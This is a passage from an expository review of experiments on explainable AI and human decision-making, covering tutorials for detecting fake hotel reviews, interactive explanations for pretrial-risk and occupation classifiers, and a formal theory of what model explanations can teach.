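Before running large experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering graduate students, mostly in computer science, use the tutorials. Four read the guidelines, four saw examples chosen by SP-LIME, four saw examples chosen by spaced repetition, and four had both the guidelines and the spaced-repetition examples. Each student then judged 20 reviews, giving a reason aloud before every answer.

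All eight who had read the guidelines remembered and used a few of them. Some found the list too long to memorise and wanted to look at it while deciding.

Seven of the 12 participants who had seen examples simply matched words they had memorised. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." All 12 were confused about why the words were highlighted and made up reasons to help themselves remember. One said, "it would be nice if it can let me know why".

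Some of the participants' theories were good. One participant, who had been through a tutorial, judged a review fake because it "didn't have anything specific to offer", much as the guidelines recommend. Another thought that nobody would spend long on a review, so it would not run past five lines. Length is a poor clue in this data, because Ott and colleagues had chosen genuine positive reviews of about the same length as the fake ones. The participant could not find that out, because the tutorial prompted people to form theories but gave them no way to test them.

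Some participants in the sessions also made a simpler mistake and thought a computer had written the fake reviews. The researchers added questions to the large experiments to check that people understood the task.

### Judging without help

Lai and colleagues then preregistered their hypotheses and ran three experiments, each with 480 American workers from Mechanical Turk. Each experiment had six groups of 80 people, and each person judged 20 test reviews. Participants earned $2.50, plus five cents for every correct answer.

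In the first experiment, five groups went through a tutorial and the sixth did not. Nobody had any help while judging the test reviews. These are the results, with the exact figures from Lai's thesis:

| Tutorial | Accuracy | Found the tutorial useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | |
| Guidelines | 60.4% | 80.0% |
| Random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| SP-LIME examples | 57.8% | 72.5% |
| Spaced-repetition examples | 57.9% | 65.0% |
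| Spaced-repetition examples and guidelines | 59.2% | 90.0% |

Every tutorial group did better than the group without a tutorial, but the difference was significant only for the guidelines and the random examples. The researchers had expected examples to beat guidelines, selected examples to beat random ones, and the combination to do best, but the tutorials did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that either selection rule was worth using.

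People's opinions of the tutorials were a poor guide to how much they had learned. The group with random examples had the highest accuracy but was the least likely to call its tutorial useful. The combined tutorial was the most popular, and 90% of the people who took it found it useful, but its advantage over no tutorial was not significant.

### Judging with coloured words

The researchers suspected that people could not remember the patterns after such a short lesson. In the second experiment, everyone took the combined tutorial, and five of the six groups also had real-time assistance.

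| Help while deciding | Accuracy | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | | |
| Unsigned highlights | 57.8% | | |
| Signed highlights | 70.7% | | |
| Signed highlights and label | 72.3% | 77.5% | 61.1% |
| The same, with guidelines | 70.5% | 76.4% | 65.8% |
| The same, with guidelines and stated accuracy | 74.0% | 80.7% | 70.5% |

Unsigned highlights made no significant difference to accuracy. All four versions with signed highlights were significantly better than no help, by 10 to 14 points, and signed highlights alone were also significantly better than unsigned ones. None of the additions to signed highlights, including the predicted label, improved accuracy significantly further.

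Lai and colleagues saw this as good for human agency, because people could do well while still making up their own minds. They thought the tutorial was useful mainly because people who had taken it could manage with signed highlights, without seeing the prediction.

A less flattering explanation for why the label added so little is that signed highlights nearly reveal the prediction. The review about the wonderful stay has seven red words and three green ones, and weighing one colour against the other roughly repeats the classifier's own sum. Participants who did this would have learned little more from the label. The experiment cannot show whether people were thinking about the words or counting colours.

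The figures on agreement are a little more encouraging. In the 2018 study, people who saw a label and shaded words agreed with right predictions only 5 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, which was not a significant difference. After the tutorial, people who saw a label and signed highlights agreed with right predictions 16 points more often, a significant difference, but they still accepted 61% of the wrong ones. The tutorial may have helped them notice mistakes, although the two studies had different participants and different highlights.

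The researchers also counted how many people beat the classifier on the same 20 reviews. In the first experiment, 2 of 480 did. In the second, 26 of the 320 people with signed highlights did, or 8.1%, a significant increase. Lai and colleagues saw some hope for complementary performance in this result. But with only 20 reviews, someone who is right 72% of the time will beat a classifier that is right 86.3% of the time in about 9% of tests by luck alone, assuming that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. So the 26 may not have known anything that the classifier had missed. Every group's average accuracy was still at least 12 percentage points below the classifier's.

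### A better model, a worse teacher

The third experiment compared the linear classifier with BERT, a neural network that Google had trained on a large amount of text. Lai and colleagues trained BERT further on the reviews, and it classified 90.9% of the test set correctly.

The highlights came from BERT by two methods. LIME produced signed highlights. Attention, the numbers with which BERT weighs the words of a text against each other, produced unsigned highlights because these numbers are never negative. Half the participants took a tutorial of ten spaced-repetition examples based on the same kind of highlights, and half had no tutorial. All participants saw highlights but no predicted labels while deciding.

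| Source of the highlights | Accuracy without tutorial | Accuracy with tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT, with LIME | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| BERT, with attention | 54.1% | 58.2% |

The tutorial and the source of the highlights both had significant effects. The tutorial result is the study's best evidence for a training phase, because it compares people who had the same help while deciding and differed only in whether they had taken a tutorial first. With the linear classifier, the tutorial added almost nine points.

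BERT was more accurate than the linear classifier, but its explanations were less useful. Comparing its attention highlights with the linear classifier's highlights is not quite fair, because the attention highlights didn't show which class each word supported. BERT's LIME highlights did, and after a tutorial people still did about eight points worse with them than with the linear classifier's.

A likely reason is that a linear classifier gives a word the same weight in every review, so someone who learns in the tutorial that "Chicago" counts towards "deceptive" can apply that to the next review. BERT's use of a word depends on the words around it, and LIME fits a new approximation to every review, so a lesson from one review may not carry over to another. Earlier work by the same group also found that the most important words vary less from text to text in linear models. Participants seem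 to have noticed the difference, as 85% found the linear classifier's tutorial useful, compared with 57.5% for LIME and 47.5% for attention.

### Why "Chicago" suggests an invented stay

The 12 students were understandably confused, since they could not tell from the highlights that fake reviewers name the city because they have no specific places to mention. Ott and colleagues connected this lack of detail with psychological research on how descriptions of real and imagined events differ. Real memories contain more sensory and concrete detail, and liars find it hard to invent where things were.

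For the same reason, one word should not decide whether a review is judged genuine. One review in Lai and Tan's study mentions "downtown Chicago", but it also describes the size of the bathroom and the walk to nearby sights, and the classifier labelled it genuine.

The reason behind a pattern can still apply where the pattern itself fails. In the original 800 reviews, strongly positive language was a sign of a fake, whereas earlier studies of lying had found that liars use more negative words. Ott and colleagues pointed out that their writers were trying to praise a hotel, so they overdid the praise. By the same logic, someone who wants to damage a hotel should overdo the criticism, and fake negative reviews are indeed more negative than genuine ones. A person who had learned only that happy words suggest a fake would get those reviews wrong.

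The word "I" is harder to explain. Earlier research had found that liars use it less, supposedly to distance themselves from the lie, but the fake hotel reviews used it more. Ott and colleagues guessed that the writers were trying to sound as if they had really been there. This explanation is plausible, but they said it needed more research. A tutorial that presented it as the reason might have taught people something false.

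The reason behind "Chicago" does not cover fakes written by hotel employees, and it also fails if someone copies a genuine review and posts it as their own. Lai and Tan mention such copying to show that text alone can never expose every fake, since the two reviews would be identical.

### The proposal

Lai and colleagues concluded that highlighting important words was not enough, and that tutorials should also help people work out why those words mattered. Because software that could propose such reasons seemed difficult to build in 2020, they suggested asking people to come up with their own theories and test them with the model. They wanted people to be able to explore the model's patterns in both the training and prediction phases. Researchers later used language models to write hypotheses.

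One suggestion was to let people ask about the importance of any word in a review, because static highlights cover only ten. If "husband" has no colour, a reader cannot tell whether the classifier gives it no weight or the eleventh-heaviest. Another suggestion was to let people add or remove words and whole sentences and see the model's new prediction. The student with the theory about length could have added a few bland sentences to a review and checked whether the prediction changed.

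Exploration in the training phase could also expose a model's weaknesses. In the invented three-word classifier, a fake review that contains only one of its words, "my", scores 0.4 and is labelled "deceptive". A learner who adds a sentence about the bathroom lowers the score to −0.2 and flips the label to "genuine". The learner knows the review is still fake because the training phase gives the true label. They have discovered that one made-up detail can fool the classifier, which they could not have learned from ten correctly classified examples.

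Exploration in the prediction phase could help someone who already knows the reason for a pattern. Suppose a review of a New York hotel compares it with one in Chicago, and the label changes from "deceptive" to "genuine" when the reader deletes "Chicago". A reader who knows why the model links that word to deception can see that the reason doesn't apply to this review, and has good grounds to overrule the prediction. Lai and colleagues hoped that people would correct models in this way. But a reader who doesn't know why "Chicago" matters might take the same change as confirmation that the review is fake.

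Testing a theory on a model can also mislead. Suppose someone correctly believes that people who invent a stay tend to name the city, and tests this by changing "Chicago" to "Boston" throughout a fake review. The invented classifier has no weight for "Boston", so the score drops by 0.9. The drop shows only that the classifier learned one city's name and not the general idea, but it makes the theory look wrong. To find out whether a theory is true of reviewers, a person has to check it against reviews whose true labels are known.

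The researchers proposed these ideas for future work, and none of their three experiments included an interactive explanation. People given static highlights and short tutorials still performed much worse than the model, and the interviews suggested that this was partly because the explanations lacked reasons. It was still unknown whether exploration would provide them.

Lai and colleagues also had doubts about their choice of task, because detecting deception might be too hard for people to learn in a short tutorial, whatever its design. Results for text might not apply to images either, because understanding a text depends on culture and life experience, while interpreting an image relies more on basic visual abilities. Their participants were university students and American online workers, who may not represent people in general, although accuracy did not differ consistently by age, gender,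 education or experience with writing reviews.

Their last concern was that people had few chances in the test to contribute anything the classifier lacked. The researchers had split the reviews at random, so the test reviews were about the same 20 hotels as the training reviews, and the classifier's patterns held in both. People might help more with reviews of a different kind, where some of those patterns fail. The large test that followed in 2021 included such cases.

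## The first large test, 2021

In 2021, Liu and colleagues built the kind of interface they had proposed the year before and tested it on 3,888 people, in both the training and prediction phases. They thought people had failed to outdo models in earlier experiments because they could not question static explanations and because the test cases had suited the model too well.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

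The random split in 2020 had produced only test reviews that resembled the model's training data, but in real use a model also has to handle cases unlike that data. Researchers call cases that resemble the training data "in-distribution" (familiar) and the others "out-of-distribution" (unfamiliar). Liu and colleagues hoped that people would be better than a model at detecting when a learned pattern no longer applied.

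They chose three tasks:

| Task | What to predict | Cases in the data | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | Whether a released defendant will be rearrested before trial or fail to appear in court | 40,551 | Aged 25 or over | Under 25 |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend within two years | 7,214 | Aged 26 or over | Under 26 |
| BIOS | Whether a biography describes a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor | 205,360 | 281 characters or more | Under 281 characters |

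The COMPAS data is named after a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk, but Liu and colleagues trained their own model on the data. For each of the three tasks, they used a linear classifier, like the invented three-word one, and trained it only on familiar cases. For instance, the ICPSR model's training data included no defendants under 25.

The researchers picked the cut-offs that made the model's accuracy fall most on unfamiliar cases. They then drew the test cases at random five times and kept the draw with the largest fall. These choices made it easier to see whether people behaved differently when the model was weak, but they also partly built in any narrowing of the accuracy gap between people and the model.

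The next table compares the model with people who had no help from it:

| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Each label was equally common in the test cases, so guessing would score 50% in the first two tasks and 20% in BIOS. On unfamiliar ICPSR cases, the model was only five percentage points better than guessing, and people matched it without any help. The model's accuracy was 13 points lower than on familiar cases, while people's was five points lower.

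Bansal and colleagues had earlier found complementary performance in judging beer reviews and answering law-school admission questions. They suggested that it is most likely when a person and a model are about equally accurate, so the size of the gap between them mattered. On familiar cases, people were six to eight points less accurate than the model in the two criminal-justice tasks, about the same gap as on the law-school questions, and 21 points less accurate in BIOS.

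### Sliders, menus and a quiz

A participant with the interactive version of ICPSR saw a defendant's real profile beside a copy, the "what-if" profile. Each profile had seven features: gender, age, race, prior arrests, prior convictions, whether the person had failed to appear in court before, and the type of offence. The participant could change the copy using sliders for age, arrests and convictions, and buttons and menus for the rest, then check whether the prediction changed. A table listed every feature with its weight. Liu and colleagues included race and gender to see how people would use them, but said that a deployed model should leave them out.

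In BIOS, participants clicked on a word to delete it from the biography and clicked again to restore it. A slider set how many words the interface highlighted, and a searchable table listed the weight of every word in the text. The table met one of the requests from 2020, since participants could now look up words that weren't highlighted.

The static version showed the model's prediction and used colour to show the direction in which each of a defendant's seven features, or each of the ten most important words in a biography, pushed it. It did not give the weights as numbers, so people with the interactive version had more information as well as more control. Later experiments tried to equalise the two.

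The training phase had six examples, or five in BIOS. The researchers chose them with SP-LIME, the rule from the 2020 tutorials that favours examples covering many important features. Participants guessed the answer, saw the true one, and took a short quiz. They had to pick a feature that counted towards the model's prediction and one that counted against it, each from two candidates, and could not continue until they got both right.

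The quiz made people look at the explanation, but it tested only whether they knew if a feature counted for or against the model's label. In one BIOS example, the model had correctly labelled a biography "teacher", and the correct answer for the feature that counted in favour was "she". A participant who picked it had learned a surface pattern about who tends to teach, but nothing about how a teacher's work differs from a professor's.

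### Six pairings

Liu and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of six combinations of help, named after what they had in the training phase and then in the prediction phase:

| Group | Training phase | Prediction phase |
|---|---|---|
| None/None | Two examples without explanations | No help |
| Static/None | Static explanations | No help |
| Static/Static | Static explanations | Static explanations |
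| Interactive/None | Interactive explanations | No help |
| Interactive/Static | Interactive explanations | Static explanations |
| Interactive/Interactive | Interactive explanations | Interactive explanations |

The groups without help in the prediction phase tested whether people could explore a model first and then do well without it, which was the most ambitious hope for the training phase. No group had simpler explanations in training than in prediction, because the researchers did not want anyone to face a new interface halfway through.

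Each task had 1,296 participants, with 216 in each group. They were American workers on Mechanical Turk, and nobody could take part twice. Each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases, drawn at random from a pool of 360. Since people saw different cases, the main measure was "accuracy gain", a person's accuracy minus the model's accuracy on the same cases. For example, someone who got six out of ten right when the model got seven had a gain of −10 percentage points.

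### More useful, but no more accurate

On familiar cases, every group in every task did significantly worse than the model. On unfamiliar cases, no group did significantly better than the model, and in BIOS every group still did significantly worse. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases for almost every group, as the researchers had expected. But they found no complementary performance, even in the criminal-justice tasks, where people and the model were close to equal, so similar accuracy is evidently not enough to produce it.

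Interactive explanations did not make people significantly more accurate than static ones did in any task, on either kind of case. They also did not reduce overtrust, although Liu and colleagues had expected people who could question the model to agree with it less when it was wrong. In ICPSR, the group with interactive explanations in both phases had the highest overall agreement with the model.

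With 216 people per group and ten cases of each kind per person, chance alone could easily move the difference between two groups by about three points, so the experiment might have missed a benefit of a point or two. It would almost certainly have detected a benefit as large as the nine points that the 2020 tutorial added for people with the linear classifier's highlights.

The Interactive/None group, who explored the model in the training phase and then decided alone, did best on unfamiliar ICPSR cases. They did slightly better than the model, while the Interactive/Interactive group did slightly worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations might help people learn but hinder them when they decide. This fits the original idea of the training phase, but the group's lead over the model was not significant, and with six groups and three tasks, some group was bound to do well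 by luck.

In ICPSR, every group agreed with wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, including the groups that saw no predictions while deciding. For those groups, "agreement" means only that they and the model happened to give the same answer. Much of the drop must therefore have come from the cases themselves rather than from people spotting the model's mistakes.

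Participants rated the interactive explanations as more useful than their own accuracy justified. In ICPSR and COMPAS, people with interactive explanations in the prediction phase were significantly more likely to call the real-time assistance useful than people with static ones, but there was no significant difference in BIOS. In COMPAS, even the Interactive/Static group was more likely to find its real-time assistance useful than the Static/Static group, although both had the same help while deciding. Exploring the model earlier seems to have made people value the coloured features more without helping them use those features better.

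People in the interactive groups also took longer, typically 12 minutes compared with seven for the others. In the 2019 student-admission experiment, the extra time came with better answers to questions about the model. Liu and colleagues measured decisions and gave no comparable test of objective understanding, so we can't tell whether people never learned how the model worked or learned it but couldn't use that knowledge.

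### Age, race and sex

After the experiment, participants in ICPSR and COMPAS named the three features that had mattered most to them. Liu and colleagues compared participants who had used an interactive explanation with those who had used only static ones. The researchers also ranked the features by how strongly each correlated with the true outcomes.

In ICPSR, people with interactive explanations named age and type of offence significantly more often, and prior convictions less often. They were less likely to name any of the three features that correlated most with the outcome: prior failures to appear, prior arrests and prior convictions. In COMPAS, they named race and sex more often, and the seriousness of the charge less often.

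People may have used the sliders and menus to look for what they already suspected. Someone who believes that young men are dangerous can change the age and sex, see the prediction change, and feel that the belief was right. Liu and colleagues warn that interactive explanations may reinforce people's biases, and suggest that this might be why accuracy did not improve.

They also call the finding preliminary and say that establishing an effect on bias would take further work. The comparison was exploratory, and it relied on people's own accounts of what had influenced them, which may be inaccurate. A person who has just spent time moving an age slider may name age only because it comes to mind. The COMPAS result is also ambiguous by the study's own standard, because race was among the three features that correlated most with the outcome, as the researchers acknowledge. They also looked for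 a link with mistakes. In ICPSR, people in the Interactive/Interactive group who disagreed with the model were wrong more often than those in the Interactive/None group, but the difference was not significant.

### Why probing stalled

Before the large experiment, Liu and colleagues watched 15 students use the interface over Zoom and asked them to think aloud. Each student worked on both ICPSR and BIOS, one with static explanations and the other with interactive ones. These sessions help explain why exploration achieved so little.

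Some students ignored the interactive console unless the researchers prompted them, while others used it so much that their sessions ran long. One student said of the controls, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another used them on the first few examples to find where the model's prediction changed, and then felt no need for them when making decisions.

In response, the researchers added an animated video of someone using the console and a counter showing people how often they had used it. They also shortened the training phase from ten examples, because workers in another pilot had found it too long and difficult. Even so, people in the large experiment can't have explored much. Twelve minutes for about 26 cases is less than half a minute per case, even if the video and instructions took no time.

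Students who learned the model's patterns could apply them too rigidly. One had seen examples in which the model predicted a violation for defendants with a drug offence and an earlier failure to appear. When a defendant with a drug offence had never failed to appear, the student overruled the model, although other features also mattered.

Two students struggled with patterns in the ICPSR model that contradicted their intuitions about the task. One asked why a violent offence counted towards the prediction that a defendant would comply with the terms of release, and thought it should count against it. The other considered drug offences minor, but the model associated them with violations. Both students could see exactly what the model did with these features but thought it was wrong.

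Liu and colleagues suggest that the pattern may arise because people accused of serious crimes have more to lose and so behave more carefully. It may also come from how the data were selected. They include only defendants whom a judge released, since nobody can know what the others would have done. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes evidence that judges treat even low-risk people as high-risk when the current charge is serious. If so, the people released despite a violent charge may have been an unusually safe group.

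If the pattern arises because defendants with more to lose are more careful, it should hold for most people who face a violent charge. If it arises from judges' caution, it could fail in a court that released such people more freely. A participant who changed the offence from "violent" to "drug" would see the same change in the prediction either way. Neither the sliders nor the table of weights contained the facts about defendants and judges needed to choose between the two reasons.

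### What else could explain the result

The result might reflect this interface more than interactive explanations in general. Liu and colleagues conclude that their implementation was insufficient, and the students' confusion supports this. An interface that guided people towards informative changes might have done better. But better instructions alone would probably not have been enough. The large experiment already had a video, reminders and a quiz, and people found the interface useful without becoming more accurate.

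Perhaps the criminal-justice tasks were too hard. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools for predicting whether defendants will fail to appear or be rearrested before trial. The tools' AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who fails to appear or is rearrested than to one who doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which online participants were right about 62% of COMPAS cases and the commercial tool about 65%. Those participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people did considerably worse in studies without such feedback. Liu and colleagues' participants saw true outcomes only in the training phase, so they had at most six chances to learn from their mistakes.

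The low ceiling matters most on unfamiliar ICPSR cases, where someone who understood the model perfectly and copied it would have been right only 55% of the time. But difficulty cannot explain why interactive explanations helped people no more than static ones on BIOS. The students found that task easier to relate to, said they understood its explanations better, and could recognise "surgery" or "phd" as a sensible clue. People in the large experiment trailed the model by 21 points on familiar biographies, so they had plenty of room to improve.

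Judges might have made better use of the interface than online workers did. Lai and colleagues note in their survey of the field that experiments on such tasks seldom use experts, and that predicting reoffending is a popular task largely because the data is easy to get. They consider it unclear whether results from online workers apply to judges.

A court trial suggests that expertise may not be enough. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half, the judge received a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score calculated from age and criminal history. Receiving the recommendation made the judge about six percentage points more likely to agree with it, but did not significantly improve the decisions. The judge received only the recommendation and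 could not explore it, so the trial does not rule out that judges would benefit from an interactive explanation.

The same trial suggests a more important difference between judges and online workers, which is that a judge in a courtroom has information the tool lacks. The judge's decisions were better than the tool's recommendations would have been on their own, especially because the tool recommended cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble. Liu and colleagues' participants saw the same seven features as the model, so they could correct it only by interpreting those features better than it did. Unfamiliar cases had made the model worse but gave people no new information. A fairer test of complementary performance would give participants facts missing from the model's data.

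Liu and colleagues chose a linear model because it is relatively easy to explain, and because people in the 2020 study had done better with a linear model's explanations than with BERT's. The students still struggled with its patterns, and the researchers expect more complex models to be even harder.

An earlier set of experiments also shows that simplicity is not enough. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a model with just two weights, for bathrooms and floor area, were best at guessing what it would predict. But when following the model more closely would have helped them, they did not do so any more than the other participants did.

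Seeing the weights even did harm when the model was badly wrong. The model valued each bathroom at $350,000, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the weights corrected such prices less than people who didn't, even though the bathroom weight should have helped them notice the error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted them from the apartment itself.

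A linear model gives people little to discover, since its table of weights already contains everything the sliders could reveal. If the effect of a prior arrest in a model depends on age, trying out combinations could uncover things that no list of weights would show. The 2021 experiment may therefore have tested interactive explanations where they had least to offer, although people would also have found the more complex model harder to understand.

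### Three suggested repairs

Liu and colleagues ended with three ideas for better interactive explanations, which they did not test. The first was for software to detect unfamiliar cases and show people how similar a case is to the model's training data.

The apartment experiments give this some support. In the last one, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed half of 800 participants a warning, in red, that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the warning moved their estimates further from the model's inflated prices. The warning also removed the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights. But the researchers had picked the odd apartments themselves, and most people know that a one-bedroom apartment rarely has three bathrooms. A warning that a defendant is younger than anyone in the model's training data would give people a reason to doubt the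 prediction, but wouldn't indicate whether it is too harsh or too lenient.

Another idea was to present each decision as a choice to agree or disagree with the model, and to help people explore the features accordingly. On unfamiliar cases, the gap between people and the model narrowed in ICPSR because people agreed less with wrong predictions, and in BIOS because they agreed more with right ones. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest helping people find reasons to reject predictions in some tasks and to accept them in others. These averages are little help with an individual case, though, because choosing whether to encourage agreement would require already knowing whether the prediction was right.

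The remaining idea was for the software to suggest counterfactual inputs, since people find it hard to think of useful ones. This would have helped the student who knew how the console worked but not what to do with it. It would have helped the student who asked about violent offences less. If the software had suggested changing the offence to a drug charge, that student would have seen the prediction shift towards a violation, which was what had made no sense to them.

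## Why a pattern does not carry its own reason, 2022 and 2023

The student who asked about violent offences could see what the model did with them, but not whether it was right to. Chen and colleagues built a formal theory around this difference in 2022 and revised it in 2023. They concluded that an explanation derived only from a model can help people learn what the model will predict. But once people have seen the prediction, the explanation can help them find the true answer or spot the model's errors only if they already know something about the task.

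### Three things to understand

The theory describes a case X, such as a hotel review, with three functions:

| Function | What it gives for case X | A person's approximation |
|---|---|---|
| f | The true answer | fᴴ: the answer the person would give |
| g | The model's prediction | gᴴ: what the person expects the model to predict |
| z | 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X), otherwise 0 | zᴴ: whether the person thinks the model is wrong |

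Suppose a review is genuine but the classifier labels it "deceptive", so z is 1. A person who expected that label and believes it is correct has understood g in this case, but is wrong about both f and z.

Chen and colleagues reviewed 30 experiments on explanations and found that every quantitative test of understanding measured knowledge of g, f or z. Forward simulation tests knowledge of g, the accuracy of people's decisions tests knowledge of f, and overtrust reveals poor knowledge of z. People who score well on one test may still score poorly on the others.

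The theory uses causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Chen and colleagues add an operation called "show", which represents giving someone a piece of information. Showing someone the prediction does not change the prediction, but it makes their belief about it match it exactly, whatever else they believe.

In an emulation task, the theory treats the true answer as already shown, because human judgement defines it. A person who also sees the prediction therefore knows whether the model is wrong. An explanation can add nothing about that case, but it may help a developer anticipate errors in others.

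In a discovery task, the person sees the model's prediction but not the correct label. With only two labels, deciding the model is wrong means choosing the other label. So when people's decisions improve, we can't tell from the results alone whether they learned to spot the model's errors or learned more about the task.

### What an explanation can teach

The first theorem is that explanations can improve people's understanding of g. Its proof starts with someone who has not seen the prediction. The prediction depends on the case and on g, while the person's guess about it depends on the case and on their existing beliefs. No arrow leads from g to the person, so for any given case their guess is independent of the prediction. An explanation connects the two because it comes from g and reaches the person. For example, someone who learns the three weights of the invented classifier can work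 out every label.

This theorem shows what a person can achieve by making full use of a good explanation. It does not guarantee that any particular method will work. As described earlier, SHAP, for example, can leave people unsure how a complex model behaves.

### What it cannot teach

The second theorem concerns a discovery task in which the person has seen the prediction but has no task-specific intuition. The proof has four steps:

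1. Software derives the explanation from g, without access to f.
2. Once g and the case are fixed, the explanation is therefore independent of the true answer and of whether the model is wrong.
3. So the explanation contains no information about the true answer beyond what g contains.
4. The model's best estimate of the true answer is its prediction, which the person has already seen.

It follows that complementary performance is impossible without task-specific intuition. A person who has none can do no better than follow every prediction, which makes the person and model together exactly as accurate as the model alone.

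Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no English. If the word "basketball" is highlighted in a text, the alien learns that the model relied on that string of letters. The alien can't tell from the highlight whether this was sensible, because that depends on what the word means.

Two imaginary worlds with the same classifier and the same review illustrate the second step. In one world the writer stayed at the hotel, and in the other the writer made the stay up. The label, the weights and the highlighted words are identical in both, so any rule the alien uses to turn them into an answer will give the same answer in both worlds and be wrong in one of them.

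The fourth step is the most open to challenge, because a model can contain more information than its label. The invented classifier labels a review "deceptive" whether it scores 0.7 or 0.05. Someone who knows that classifiers tend to make more mistakes on close calls could use the scores to judge which label is more likely to be wrong, without knowing anything about hotels. This would improve their knowledge of z, if that includes knowing how likely an error is. But if the classifier were right on more than half of the close calls, following its label would still be the best choice, so the scores would not make their decisions more accurate. The corollary still holds, although the scores would help someone who could pass doubtful cases to an expert.

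### What intuition adds

Chen and colleagues describe two judgements that people can make about an explanation if they know something about the task. A judgement of relevance concerns whether the model used the right information. For instance, a person may think that race should not be used to predict whether someone will reoffend. A judgement of mechanism concerns whether the information changes the prediction in the right direction. Someone who believes that educated people reoffend less will doubt a prediction of reoffending that is based on a high level of education.

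In both examples, the explanation activates knowledge the person already had. They may have known that education lowers the risk, but they could not use this to challenge the model until they saw that it had treated education as raising the risk. An explanation may also expand a person's intuition by leading them to a new idea about the task that they can apply to later cases. That is harder because the person has to work out a reason that the explanation doesn't contain, such as why people who invent a hotel stay name the city.

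Activated knowledge helps only if it is correct. The first version of the paper gives "Chicago" as an example of a word that intuition can rightly dismiss as irrelevant to deception, but then explains why the word is a reliable clue.

An invented example shows how much correct intuition could help. A classifier labels 80 of 100 hotel reviews correctly. Ten of the reviews quote the hotel's advertising, and it gets only three of these right because it mistakes the quoted praise for the reviewer's own. The highlighted words in these ten reviews all fall inside quotation marks. A reader who knows that guests mostly quote advertisements to complain about them recognises the problem and reverses all ten labels, which makes seven of them correct instead of three.

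| Reviews | Number | Classifier right | Right after the reader's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the advertising | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| All others | 90 | 77 | 77 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 84 |

The pair reaches 84%, which is complementary performance if the reader alone would have scored less than that.

Reversing the labels works only because the classifier is right on fewer than half of these ten reviews. If it had been right on six, it would still have been unusually weak on this group, but reversing the labels would have reduced the number of correct answers from six to four. Good grounds for doubting a model therefore don't always justify overruling it.

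The reader also has to recognise which reviews belong to the group. Reversing a label inside the group gains 0.4 correct answers on average, while reversing one outside it loses about 0.7. If seven of the reader's ten reversals fall inside the group, the reader and classifier together still do slightly better than the classifier alone, but if only six do, they do worse.

### Guessing incomes

To test whether people use intuition in this way, Chen and colleagues asked 242 online participants to judge whether someone earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles, which gave only age and education. Half described people aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree, and half described people aged 46 to 49 who had only been to middle school. Each profile came with a prediction and an explanation that named the more important feature. The researchers wrote the predictions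 and explanations themselves instead of using a real model, so they could control how well each one fitted people's intuitions.

For 106 participants, the profiles called the features "A" and "B" and gave their values as plain numbers, which left little for intuition to work on. The other 136 saw the real names and first answered questions about their beliefs. Seventy of them held both of the intuitions that the researchers had assumed, namely that education matters more than age (relevance) and that income rises with both (mechanism). These are the results for those 70:

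| Prediction | Feature named in the explanation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate earns more, or middle-school leaver earns less | Education | 90.7% |
| The same | Age | 83.6% |
| Graduate earns less, or middle-school leaver earns more | Age | 25.0% |
| The same | Education | 22.1% |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because their predictions are identical. Naming age instead of education made the explanation conflict with both intuitions, since it implied that a graduate earned more because they were young. Agreement fell by a statistically significant seven percentage points, or ten answers out of 140. The much lower agreement in the last two rows may have little to do with the explanations. Chen and colleagues point out that someone who ignored the explanations would also have rejected predictions that seemed wrong.

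The researchers also expected people without intuitions to follow the model more. They report that the group with hidden names agreed with 70.6% of predictions, against 54.3% for the group with real names. But the paper's appendix breaks down the hidden-name group's agreement by type of profile, and those figures range from 39% to 49% and average 45%. Everyone saw one profile of each type, so that average should be 70.6%. If the appendix is right, people without intuitions followed the model less, which contradicts the hypothesis.

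Chen and colleagues present the experiment as support for their framework and say that it does not directly validate the theorems. The theorems follow from assumptions about an idealised person, and an experiment can only show whether real people behave in a similar way. The experiment also measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it suggests that intuition affects which predictions people accept, but not that intuition improves their decisions.

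### Real people are not ideal reasoners

The theory is compatible with Lai and Tan's 2018 experiment, even though shading the important words in that experiment helped people who could already see the predicted label. The second theorem concerns the best a person could do, and these people would have done even better by always following the label. The shading only led them to reject fewer correct predictions.

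Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed that experiment in *Explanations are a Means to an End* and found that the accuracy gains from real and random shading had overlapping margins of error. Random shading contains no information about g, so much of the benefit probably did not come from understanding the model.

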